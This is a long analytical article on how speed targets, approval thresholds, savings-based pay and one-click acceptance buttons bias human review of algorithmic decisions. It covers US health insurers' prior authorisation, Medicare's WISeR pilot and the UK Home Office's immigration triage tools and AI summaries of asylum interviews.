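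Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they argue that PxDx violates a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims. Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding. An insurer can reject a wrongly coded claim without making any medical judgement, but van Terheyden's letter said the test was "not medically necessary", which is a medical reason.

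### A dashboard for doctors who had the file

The second set of reports concerns requests for costlier care, such as surgery and life-saving drugs. Debby Day, a Cigna medical director for about 15 years, told Rucker and Armstrong that the company cared more about speed than being right (*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*). Cigna's nurses could approve requests but not refuse them, according to an extract on the blog Angry Bear. Doctors therefore received the cases nurses wanted to refuse or were unsure about.

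According to another extract, on beSpacific, a doctor could refuse a request by pasting in the nurse's wording. Day instead read the patient's records, guidelines and medical studies, and finished fewer cases than many colleagues. Ethical Psychology (2024), a blog that summarises the story, says Cigna expected some reviews to take as little as four minutes. The company warned Day in late 2020 to work faster or risk dismissal. Newser reports that Day later went on a performance plan and retired in 2022.

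The dashboard favoured refusals because a nurse had usually drafted one, and disagreeing with the draft took much longer. If nurses had drafted approvals, the same dashboard would have favoured approvals.

Much of this account comes from one employee in dispute with the company, although the reporters also examined dashboards from January and February 2022. Cigna described Day as "disgruntled" and denied encouraging refusals. It called the dashboard inaccurate without explaining how, and said it was reassessing the dashboard's use. If Day is right that speed favoured refusals, Cigna's records should show that the fastest doctors refused a larger share of requests than slower colleagues with a similar mix of cases.

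### Moving EviCore's threshold

EviCore, which Cigna has owned since 2018, handles prior authorisation for more than 100 insurers, covering about 100 million people. Former employees told ProPublica that the company's algorithm estimates the chance that a request will be approved. Requests that score above a threshold are approved automatically, and the rest go to nurses and doctors, though only doctors can refuse them. Five former employees said the company could raise the threshold to send more requests to reviewers, which some insiders called turning "the dial".

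In an invented example with accurate predictions, 600 of 1,000 requests have a predicted chance of approval of at least 95%. Another 250 fall between 75% and 95%, averaging 88%, and the other 150 average 50%. With the threshold at 75%, reviewers see 150 requests and refuse 75, so the denial rate is 7.5%. Raising the threshold to 95% sends them the 250 as well, and they refuse 30 of those. The denial rate rises to 10.5%, although the reviewers' standards haven't changed. The share of reviewed requests that they refuse falls from 50% to 26%, so they would look more lenient in an audit.

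The 30 extra refusals may be waste that the lower threshold let through, or some may be mistakes, since a higher threshold also sends reviewers more sound requests. Suppose 20 of the 250 deserve refusal, and reviewers refuse all 20 but also refuse 10 of the 230 sound ones. They have decided 96% of these files correctly, but a third of the extra refusals are wrong.

EviCore's contracts gave it a reason to move the threshold. Some insurers pay a flat fee, but under a "risk contract" EviCore takes over the cost of a type of care. If an insurer normally spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore limits the cost to $9 million, it keeps the other $1 million or shares it with the insurer. EviCore also promised to save insurers $3 for every $1 they spent on its services. Former employees said the company adjusted the algorithm when savings looked too small to justify a contract, sometimes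 without telling the client. When doctors or employers complained about refusals, insurers could ask EviCore to adjust it to reduce refusals.

EviCore says it uses algorithms only to speed up approvals, and that the teams developing them and handling contracts work separately from reviewers. That separation may protect reviewers from pressure, but the threshold affects the denial rate even if reviewers know nothing about the contract. Former staff also described more direct pressure. One said executives asked for closer attention to the guidelines when a client's savings were low. The company denies interpreting its guidelines differently for different clients.

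Reviewers also had a speed target. Gail Miller, a former EviCore doctor, had to decide at least 15 cases an hour, often outside her specialty. That leaves little time for a case like John Cupp's. Cupp, 61, was short of breath and his heart was pumping poorly. EviCore twice refused a catheter examination, which typically costs about $3,500, and later approved a stress test that costs about $315. Cupp died the day after the stress test. Three of the four heart specialists ProPublica consulted considered the catheter examination appropriate. The fourth would have chosen the stress test because Cupp had not reported chest pain.

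Denial rates alone cannot show how much the threshold matters. EviCore fully or partly refused almost 20% of requests in Arkansas, compared with about 7% across Medicare Advantage in 2022, but EviCore specialises in expensive procedures. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports a KFF analysis in which insurers' denial rates ranged from 2% to 25% in 2025. Some of that range presumably reflects different patients and services.

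### When an approval counts as a mistake

CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, estimated the cost of errors its software might make. In 2019 it was developing a model to predict whether its staff would approve a stay in a hospital or other inpatient facility. CVS trained the model on decisions made between January 2017 and September 2018 and tested it on later requests. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained a presentation comparing two settings for the model.

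With the "Maximize savings" setting, the model approved requests only when the saving in staff time exceeded the expected cost of paying for care that staff would have refused. With "Maximize auto-approvals", it approved more requests, until the two were equal. On nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests, the first setting produced a net saving of about $3.6 million and the second a net loss of more than $400,000. The second setting saved about $4 million more in staff time than the first, but added over $8 million in medical costs.

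CVS attributed those medical costs to "Mistakes", meaning automatic approvals of requests that its personnel thought should have been denied. The "Mistake" rate was 1.5% at the first setting and 2.1% at the second. As Senate staff describe it, the calculation included no corresponding cost for valid requests that CVS personnel denied.

The savings target enters the tool through this definition. Let p be the predicted chance that staff would approve a request, A the saving from not having them read it, and L the cost of the care. Automatic approval then pays when

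(1 − p) × L < A

In October 2022, CVS estimated that automating 174,000 approvals would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or $76 each. Its 225,000 denials had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,100 each. At these rough averages, automatic approval saves money only if reviewers would have approved more than 99.3% of the requests. Wrongly approving seven requests would cancel the savings from automating 1,000 approvals.

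In this test, rehabilitation and nursing stays had a "Mistake" rate of 5.2%, compared with 0.5% for acute hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 2.0% of requests for such stays, compared with 12.2% of requests across Medicare Advantage.

A model that predicted staff decisions perfectly would still repeat any bias towards refusal. If 13% of the denials were wrong, as in the Inspector General's audit, about one "Mistake" in eight would have been a correct approval. CVS could have asked independent clinicians to check a sample of the disputed files, and added a penalty for each valid request refused. The same predictions would then justify more automatic approvals.

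This is evidence of how CVS valued errors, but it does not show that particular patients were harmed. The company did not use these models to decide admissions in the years the Senate staff examined. It introduced one in May 2023, only for skilled nursing facilities, and said it had continued trying to approve more requests automatically. It also said its software could not issue final denials.

CVS could also increase denials by reviewing more requests. Between 2019 and 2022, post-acute requests subject to prior authorisation rose by 57.5%, while enrolment grew by about 40%. The denial rate stayed fairly stable, so denials rose with requests. In 2022 the company shelved a plan to require fewer authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

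### Paying Medicare's reviewers from savings

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, rarely required prior authorisation before 2026. In January of that year the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year pilot in six states. It covers more than a dozen kinds of procedure, including steroid injections for back pain. Private companies, mostly technology firms, review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI. If a doctor does not request authorisation in advance, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

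There are serious reasons for such reviews. In its request for applications, CMS cites an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of American health spending. Insurers point to studies that found 20% to 45% of some treatments wasteful or ineffective. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* notes that unnecessary procedures can also cause pain, bleeding and infection. Some providers bill for expensive skin substitutes, a type of wound covering, that may not help the patient. A doctor who earns a fee for each injection has a reason to give too many, so an outside check makes sense. WISeR also excludes emergencies and services that would be dangerous to delay. But estimates of total waste do not show that a reviewer can tell which requests are wasteful.

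Even accurate reviews would address only part of the cost, because reviewers cannot lower the price of the treatments they approve. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes, which are used to cover wounds, account for the vast majority of spending on WISeR services, and that higher prices largely explain the growth.

The companies earn a share of the savings from their refusals. According to *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS calculates the payment for each qualifying refusal issued before a service is provided by starting with average regional spending on that service, then applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. If the result were $100, for example, the company would earn $100 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. Hanson (2026) explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the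 contractors that normally process Medicare claims are instead reimbursed for the cost of their reviews.

CMS has several safeguards against unjustified refusals. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits decisions and reduces payments to companies that are inaccurate or late. It can also remove a company from the pilot. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The company pays for each review but receives at most one payment per patient for a given service. If the doctor or patient gets the refusal overturned, the company loses its payment.

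These rules weaken the incentive to refuse claims but do not remove it. In the $100 example, if doctors give up after 30% of wrongful refusals and get the rest overturned, a wrongful refusal earns an average of $30, less the cost of handling resubmissions. Apart from the clinician's own review, only the audits can catch refusals that nobody contests. Cigna's doctors signed every PxDx refusal too, so requiring a clinician's review does not guarantee that someone has read the records.

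Between January and March, CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies in the pilot. One had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Another had "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the rules. The first company accepted responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) published the letters in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them. Cohen (2026) reports in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that earlier records from the same lawsuit included reports of patient harm. Hanson notes that the warning letters do not show whether patients lost care they needed.

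The first study compared the pilot states with the rest of the country from 2024 to June 2026. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. Without adjustment, injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere, according to *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026).

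These are changes in treatment, not denial rates, so they include patients whose doctors never requested approval. EviCore calls this drop in requests the "sentinel effect". Requests for heart scans in Vermont's Medicaid programme fell by 38% in a little over a year while EviCore was reviewing them. The company says doctors learn to stop ordering inappropriate care, while doctors say they give up on legitimate requests because approval is so hard to get. In WISeR, Medicare saves money when a doctor doesn't submit a request, but the reviewing company earns nothing from it.

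The reduction in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Some early delays may have ended, or doctors may have learned what paperwork to send. Michael Barnett, one of the researchers, warned in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that the extra work might bring relatively little change in who gets care. The study could not determine whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Congress may end the pilot before this is known, because the temporary spending law keeping it running expires on 11 December 2026.

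### What happens to an incomplete file

When a scan or treatment history is missing, the reviewer has little evidence to judge the claim with. The likely result depends on the target and on who has to meet it.

| System | Target and who carries it | Likely effect on an incomplete file |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna PxDx | Savings for the insurer; a monthly speed scorecard for each doctor | A missing or wrong diagnosis can cause a refusal, and nobody opens the file |
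| Cigna dashboard | Cases cleared by each doctor | Accepting the nurse's proposed refusal is faster than finding the record |
| EviCore | Savings for the company; cases per hour for reviewers | A low score sends the request to a reviewer with about four minutes |
| CVS model | Medical cost of "Mistakes", built into the model | Uncertainty keeps the request from automatic approval |
| WISeR | Share of averted spending for the company | A refusal earns money unless the doctor gets it overturned |

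A doctor reviewing claims can resist a speed target, as Day did with some personal consequences, but cannot resist EviCore's threshold or CVS's price on errors in the same way, because both take effect before the file reaches the reviewer. Bans on rewarding reviewers for denials, covered in a later section, might not affect either.

EviCore says missing information is its most common reason for refusing a request. Such a refusal can be reasonable, since an insurer should not have to pay for care without evidence that the patient needs it. But a reviewer with four minutes has little chance to call the doctor's office. A lawsuit accused Carelon, EviCore's largest competitor, of causing the gaps itself by setting its fax machines to accept only 5 to 10 pages, then refusing longer requests for lack of documentation. Carelon denied this and settled for $13 million.

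WISeR lets doctors resubmit a request any number of times to supply missing records, and its quality audits should discourage careless refusals. But an auditor might still count the refusal of an incomplete file as accurate, even if the missing page would have shown that Medicare covered the treatment. CMS could reduce that problem by treating such requests as pending and not paying the company for them until the company has asked for the missing records.

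## The Home Office enforcement tool that asks for reasons only when staff disagree

A Cigna doctor could accept a nurse's proposed refusal much faster than he or she could reject it. The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a triage tool with a similar imbalance in its interface. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends the next step in an enforcement case. Caseworkers can accept the recommendation without giving a reason, but they have to explain a rejection.

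### Rules, a ranked list and two buttons

Home Office staff write IPIC's rules, and the tool does not learn from past decisions. Each rule includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions. A hypothetical rule might pick out everyone who has lost a final appeal and holds a valid passport, and suggest that a caseworker consider returning them to their home country. IPIC applies its rules to as many records as possible. Managers narrow the results to suit their priorities, and caseworkers get a ranked list, which is meant to save them from searching for the next suitable case.

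The Home Office gave this description during a dispute over access to documents. It appears in the *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information.

The Home Office says IPIC only suggests which case to move forward next, and never whether to grant an application or bail. The campaign group Privacy International disputes this in its article *Automating the hostile environment*, citing training materials that mention recommendations on bail conditions, returns and the status of EU citizens. The ICO read the unredacted documents and sided with the Home Office. Still, the Home Office defines accepting a recommendation as finding that the immigration action is appropriate, which goes beyond choosing which case to handle next.

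According to the user manuals, which the Home Office released with redactions in October 2024, a caseworker who rejects a recommendation to return someone ticks boxes for the reasons and writes an explanation, while accepting it takes one click and no explanation. Caseworkers also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that this design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations.

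Asking caseworkers why they rejected a recommendation is reasonable, because their answers can help rule-writers find faulty rules. Requiring reasons for acceptances too would slow down the handling of sound recommendations. But if caseworkers record nothing when they accept a recommendation, an auditor cannot tell whether they considered it carefully or accepted it without reading it.

The required explanation is better evidence of a push towards acceptance than the longer window for changing a rejection, which could work in either direction. The longer window makes a rejection less final, which might encourage a hesitant caseworker to reject. It could also give a manager more time to get the rejection reversed, while a hasty acceptance soon can no longer be changed.

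Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action. Staff still have to enter it in the main casework system, so accepting may not always be quicker overall than rejecting. But if managers count enforcement actions, explaining a rejection takes time without adding to the count, unlike entering an action.

### When a rejection is worth the trouble

Let p be the caseworker's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong. H is the harm from a wrong acceptance that the caseworker feels answerable for, and c is the extra cost of rejecting. Leaving other consequences aside for now, the caseworker rejects only if

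p × H > c

which means that p has to exceed c/H.

In an invented example, rejecting a recommendation takes six minutes longer than accepting it, and the caseworker would give up 60 minutes to avoid being answerable for a wrong acceptance. The caseworker then rejects any recommendation with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The person facing removal may lose something worth far more than an hour, but that loss affects the choice only as far as the caseworker feels answerable for it.

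With a volume target, the caseworker has to take the six minutes from another file or from their own evening. If each minute is now worth three times as much to the caseworker, c rises to 18 and the threshold to 30%.

Suppose a caseworker receives 100 recommendations. Eighty have a 3% chance of being wrong, 15 have a 20% chance and five have a 60% chance. Without the target, the caseworker rejects the 20 in the last two groups. With the target, the caseworker accepts the 15 borderline ones and rejects only the five most likely to be wrong. A manager could point to those five rejections as a sign that staff still think for themselves.

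About three of the 15 borderline recommendations are wrong, so about three more people wrongly face action. The other 12 are sound, and the caseworker was previously rejecting those too. Reading the files more closely might show which are wrong, but the target also discourages the caseworker from spending time on that.

A caseworker may open a file with no particular suspicion, knowing that 5% of recommendations are wrong and that a full reading would reveal which. In that 5% of cases, reading avoids a harm of 60 but adds a burden of 6, so on average it is worth 0.05 × (60 − 6) = 2.7 minutes of the caseworker's time. Under the target, each minute counts three times as much. The burden rises to 18 and the average benefit falls to 0.05 × (60 − 18) = 2.1, so reading is worth only 2.1 ÷ 3 = 0.7 minutes, or 42 seconds.

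Removing the requirement to explain a disagreement would not help much. With c at zero, reading is worth three minutes without the target and one minute with it. In this example, the target discourages reading far more than the unequal buttons do, although the buttons matter more once the caseworker has a doubt.

### What a recommendation adds to the cost of disagreeing

The calculation so far leaves out what happens to a caseworker who rejects a recommendation that was right. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a theoretical paper first circulated in 2022, Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess argue that a recommendation gives the reviewer information about the case, as its designers intend, but also becomes a default, so the reviewer is worse off simply for departing from it.

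McLaughlin and Spiess give institutional reasons for this, such as wanting to avoid an audit, and a psychological one. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and the recommendation may become the reference point from which they measure a loss. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the reviewer follows recommendations too often, even without automation bias or any mistake about the evidence.

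To apply the idea to IPIC, let G be the cost that a caseworker expects from rejecting a sound recommendation. The person might disappear or commit a crime, for example, leaving the caseworker's written explanation on file. The caseworker now rejects only if p × H exceeds c + (1 − p) × G, or

p > (c + G) / (H + G)

With H still at 60, the thresholds are as follows.

| Expected cost of a wrong rejection | No volume target (c = 6) | Volume target (c = 18) |
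|---|---|---|
| None (G = 0) | 10% | 30% |
| Half the cost of a wrong acceptance (G = 30) | 40% | 53% |

Under both pressures, the caseworker accepts some recommendations that are probably wrong. Removing the target lowers the threshold to 40%, and removing the fear of a wrong rejection lowers it to 30%.

Some of G would exist without the software, since failing to act on a case can have consequences too. The effect McLaughlin and Spiess describe is the amount the recommendation adds to G. The Home Office says that the final decision always rests with the caseworker, which ought to raise H but may also raise G. A caseworker who wrongly accepts a recommendation can at least say that the tool made it.

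McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding some recommendations, and show that this can improve decisions in their model. Withholding makes most sense when the reviewer has good evidence of their own. IPIC could show a caseworker the record without suggesting an action, although a high position in a ranked list would still be a hint.

### What is known about the targets

The Home Office told the ICO that "There are no targets on levels of accept and rejects" in IPIC, and that it encourages staff to reject recommendations when the action is not appropriate. Even if there were no such targets, caseworkers could still have had targets for the number of cases they closed or removals they contributed to.

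Privacy International suggests that officials may approve recommendations without much thought because of "punishing targets and casework backlogs", but it infers this pressure and gives no evidence for the targets. The manuals document only that disagreeing with a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it.

Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that handles removals, has had numerical targets in the past. The Guardian reported in April 2018 on a leaked memo that mentioned a target of 12,800 enforced returns for 2017–18. Amber Rudd, then Home Secretary, resigned that month after wrongly telling MPs that there were no removals targets. That target covered the whole organisation for one year, so it is not evidence that the caseworkers who later used IPIC had individual quotas.

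There is better evidence about staff who decide asylum claims, whose AI tools are covered in the next section. *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023*, a report by the independent inspector of the immigration system (ICIBI), cites a 2021 inspection which found that pressure to meet targets had harmed these staff's morale and led people to leave. Enforcement caseworkers do a different job, so the finding should not be treated as evidence about them.

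Neither the decision notice nor Privacy International's accounts give an acceptance rate for IPIC. Such a figure would help but could easily mislead. In the example with 100 recommendations, about 92 are sound, so a reviewer who made no mistakes would accept about 92%. The caseworker without a target accepts 80%, and the one with a target accepts 95%. The caseworker with the target is closer to 92% but accepts more than five wrong recommendations, while the other accepts between two and three.

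The Home Office said in November 2023, when it first answered the request that led to the ICO decision, that it reviews all the tool's data and business rules every year, using random samples. As described, these checks would find a badly written rule or faulty data. To find out whether caseworkers accept recommendations they should reject, the Home Office would need to audit a sample of accepted cases.

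A good rule applied to a wrong record still produces a wrong recommendation. Privacy International says the Home Office has listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status in thousands of cases. A caseworker who checks only that record may not notice the error. The correction might be in a letter from the person's solicitor, which takes longer to find and read.

### Reviews of GPS tags and the 2025 complaint

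A second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), supports decisions about people who must wear a GPS ankle tag as a condition of immigration bail. The Home Office reviews each case every three months, and the tool can recommend keeping the tag or moving the person to a non-wearable device that requires them to submit biometric information several times a day. Staff used the tool for more than 1,700 reviews in 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day, according to Home Office figures reported in Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. Without the number of reviewers, this rate does not show how long each review took.

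The tool also calculates a "harm score", which sets the minimum time before someone can stop wearing the ankle tag. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), the score appears to take effect without meaningful human intervention. If so, a careful reviewer has little chance to correct it, as with EviCore's threshold. The group says that reviewers can only accept or reject the tool's recommendations.

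Privacy International also found signs of an unpublished policy under which any period when a tag is out of contact counts as a breach of bail. A tag can lose contact because its wearer is avoiding the authorities or because its battery has run out. The wearer's explanation could help a reviewer tell which happened, but wearers may not know that the Home Office has recorded a breach, and so may have no reason to explain.

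On 18 August 2025 the group complained to the ICO about both tools. It argues that the Home Office has not given a clear legal basis for them or properly informed the people affected, and that human review is inadequate, partly because staff using IPIC have to give reasons only when they disagree with it. It wants the ICO to make the Home Office stop processing personal data with the tools, or at least bring them into line with data protection law. A later section covers the legal test for meaningful human involvement in a decision.

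The outcome of the complaint is unclear. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating, but quoted no statement from it. The ICO's 2024 decision accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, but it does not resolve the complaint. That decision was about whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, and the ICO relied on the department's explanations and user guides without testing how caseworkers behaved. An earlier complaint from Privacy International succeeded, and the ICO found that the Home Office had failed to assess how intrusive GPS tagging was, particularly for vulnerable people.

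### Compulsory review of suspected sham marriages

The Home Office had already changed the role of reviewers for another triage tool, which sorted referrals of couples suspected of marrying to gain an immigration advantage. The tool was a random forest, a machine learning model that combines the results of many decision trees built from past cases. It rated some referrals "red" for possible investigation. According to an article from the Legal Action Group, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, spent years trying to find out how the tool worked.

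The Home Office's equality assessment seemed to indicate that staff did not review every red referral before an investigation began. In early 2023, as the charity prepared a legal challenge, the Home Office said manual review had been compulsory for every red referral since "at least the end of 2021".

Compulsory review means someone is supposed to look at the case before the couple faces an investigation, but it would not by itself make disagreeing with the tool any easier. If reviewers had to give reasons for clearing a couple but not for investigating one, they would have the same incentive to agree with the tool as staff using IPIC. IPIC's recommendations already go to a person, so requiring human review of every case would add nothing there.

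IPIC's recommendations are also easier to check than the other tool's, because its rules are conditions that a caseworker could in principle compare with the file. The other tool uses a random forest, which gives no such simple reason for a red rating. The Home Office disclosed only two of that tool's original eight criteria, the couple's age difference and their shared travel arrangements. Many genuine couples have a large age gap, so a reviewer would need other evidence to decide whether the rating was right, such as how the couple met or whether they live together.

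Staff can still discover during an investigation that they were wrong to open it, but by then the couple will have been through it. Staff may also find it easier to justify investigating, since they can say they are only gathering more evidence. That makes them feel responsible for less harm, so they need to be surer that the marriage is genuine before they clear a couple.

The charity first learned of possible gaps in manual review from a document that was out of date because the Home Office had changed its procedure. By 2023 the tool also used six criteria instead of eight, and the Home Office had not said when or why it changed them. The IPIC manuals could also go out of date, since they show only how the screens worked when the Home Office released the manuals. If the Home Office has since started asking caseworkers for reasons when they accept a recommendation, the comparison of effort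 will need redoing.

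## AI summaries of asylum interviews, judged by minutes saved

The Home Office has two more AI tools for the staff who decide asylum claims. One summarises the claimant's interview, and the other finds and summarises the department's information on conditions in the claimant's country. Unlike IPIC, which makes recommendations in enforcement cases, neither tool makes a recommendation. Ministers have promoted both mainly by citing the minutes they save.

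### Claims that rest on one person's account

To qualify as a refugee, a person has to show a well-founded fear of persecution in their home country. Few claimants can prove this with documents, since people who flee often leave their papers behind and secret police rarely record beatings. Most claims therefore depend on whether the caseworker believes the claimant's own account, which is given in a long interview, often through an interpreter.

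Contradictions weigh heavily in that judgement. Some show that a story is false, but others have innocent causes, such as a different calendar, an interpreter's choice of word or a memory disordered by trauma. People may also hide something at first, such as a rape, and disclose it later. In August 2026 UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, recommended that late evidence should not automatically count against someone appealing a refusal, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, a legal information service.

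In an invented example, a claimant says early in the interview that police held him for about a week, he thinks. Thirty pages later he says eleven days. When the caseworker asks why, he explains that he had counted only the police station, and that soldiers then held him in a camp for four days and beat him. A summary might say that police detained him for a week, which omits both his uncertainty and the camp. Or it might say that he gave inconsistent accounts of his detention, which is true but, without his explanation, could lead the caseworker to doubt everything else he said. A summary arranged by topic could also obscure whether he joined a banned party before or after the beating, and so whether his membership could have been the reason for it.

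Human readers make these mistakes too. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and a tired caseworker may miss a detail late in the transcript that a good summary would put in its first paragraph. So the tool is a sensible idea, and the question is how often its summaries leave out something important.

### What the pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two tools. Each pilot compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) uses a large language model to summarise interview transcripts. The Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) is a chat interface for the Home Office's country notes, which summarise other reports. Caseworkers using APS are supposed to open the full note before relying on it.

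| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Staff with / without the tool | 60 / 15, then 45 / 15 | 50 / 30 |
| Cases logged with / without the tool | 334 / 95 | 270 / 214 |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The Home Office chose two offices for each pilot because they were available, and staff logged their own times. The 23 minutes saved were a 32% reduction, so staff must have taken about 72 minutes to review a transcript without a summary and about 49 with one. APS saved 37 minutes, about 12 before the interview and 25 while staff wrote the decision.

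The government estimates that the two tools together save around an hour per case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). That matches the sum of the two figures, but the pilots involved different staff in different offices, and neither tested whether a caseworker with both tools saves both amounts.

Another problem with the ACS figure is that the pilot measured the time people save with summaries that someone else has already checked. Technical specialists, who advise caseworkers and check their work, reviewed every summary before caseworkers saw any. They removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary.

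Bad summaries have a fairly small effect on the average time saved. If 91 summaries in 100 save 23 minutes each and the nine bad ones save nothing, the average is about 21 minutes. If each bad one wastes 20 minutes, the average is about 19. But a caseworker who trusts a bad summary saves 23 minutes too, so the average is highest when nobody notices the mistakes.

The 23-minute saving also excludes the time specialists spent comparing each summary with the transcript. If that took more than 21 minutes per summary, the pilot used more of the department's time than it saved. That seems quite possible for a document that takes a caseworker over an hour to review.

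The evaluation's other much-quoted figure is that 23% of users, or six of the 26 who answered the survey, were not fully confident in the summaries they received. The Home Office left out the survey from the second phase because only six people answered it. About three-quarters of the 26 respondents said the tool helped them understand a case quickly, and 65% would have kept using it, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. This figure and the 23% could both be right, since a caseworker who finds one mistake may still trust the rest.

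The pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result, presumably because they looked for the passages themselves. APS did give references, and users reported that its information and references were sufficient for 82% of their queries.

### Whether the summary replaces the transcript

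Ministers say that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that this is hard to reconcile with the time saving, because the 23 minutes saved are time spent reviewing transcripts. On this view, the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

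A summary can save time even when the caseworker still reads the full transcript, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster. Many caseworkers also decide claims from interviews they conducted themselves, and pilot users described the summary as a refresher. Skimming the transcript is fairly safe for a caseworker who remembers the interview, but not for one who has taken over a colleague's interview. The pilot results do not separate these two situations.

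The time officials spent writing summaries may also have been useful. Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* argues that officials who write their own summaries use them to order their thoughts and become confident in a decision. The group, which campaigns for digital rights, offers this as an opinion, without a test to support it. It fits ordinary experience of taking notes, though some caseworkers may have taken poor notes or none.

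To look for effects on decisions, Home Office staff checked a sample of them and recorded the results in Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. They upheld a similar share of decisions made with and without each tool, and never gave the tool as a reason for rejecting a decision. The check was too weak to show that the tools neither improved nor harmed decisions, although the department took the results as a sign of this.

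One reason is the small number of cases. The Home Office checked only some of the 334 decisions made with summaries and the 95 made without, and did not publish how many. Even if it had checked them all, chance alone could have produced a gap of about 11 percentage points in the share rated satisfactory, so a rise in wrong decisions from 7% to 12% could have gone unnoticed.

The checking was also poor at the time. *An inspection of asylum casework June 2025* (Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, 2026) reports that senior caseworkers reviewed the technical specialists' quality work and rated only 28% of it satisfactory for decisions. That figure is for the year from April 2024, which covers both pilots. The specialists who removed the bad summaries had the same job title, so they may have missed some.

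A missing fact is hard to trace back to a summary. Someone would have to compare the decision with the transcript to notice that the caseworker had ignored the army camp, and read the summary too to learn why. The Home Office explored over-reliance by interviewing 11 users of the summaries, none of whom felt that a summary had influenced their decision. Caseworkers could honestly say this even if a summary had affected their decision by leaving out a fact they didn't know about.

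### The 203 summaries checked after the rollout

The Home Office gave APS to all asylum caseworkers by July 2025. On 20 April 2026 Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, answered a parliamentary question about error rates by citing the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%. ACS went live a week later. On 28 April, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), Norris said the arrangements for evaluating ACS and collecting feedback were still "being set out".

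Open Rights Group spent six months obtaining records about both tools through freedom of information requests and questions from two MPs. Its October 2026 briefing, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, reports that specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, a figure based on 203 checked summaries and an estimate of the total. News reports also gave the result of the first check, in which 45 of the 203 failed.

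The 0.3% is the less reliable of the two figures. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* bases it on an estimated total of 70,000 cases. Illingworth explains that this is four months at 17,515 cases a month, and that the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. But ACS went live on 27 April, so the period was little more than three months. At the same monthly rate, the total would be about 55,000 cases and the share nearly 0.4%. Even 55,000 looks high. Fewer than 50,000 cases were waiting for a first decision in November 2025, and a case can count as handled without anyone summarising an interview, so the true share could be 1% or more.

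For estimating the failure rate, the number of summaries checked matters more than the share. If the specialists chose them at random, 203 are enough to estimate the rate to within about 6 percentage points, whether the total was 20,000 or 70,000. But after the rollout, specialists checked only a few summaries in every thousand, or perhaps one in a hundred, so caseworkers received nearly all the bad ones. In the pilot, specialists had tried to catch every bad summary before a caseworker read it.

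The 45 failures are not final either. Illingworth, quoting the disclosure, reports that 139 summaries passed the first check, which leaves 19 that neither passed nor failed. Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second check, where 30 of 56 failed. If all 56 came from the original sample of 203, the second check confirmed failures in 15% of that sample. That would leave eight of the 64 summaries that did not pass at first unaccounted for. If all eight were bad, the figure would be 19%.

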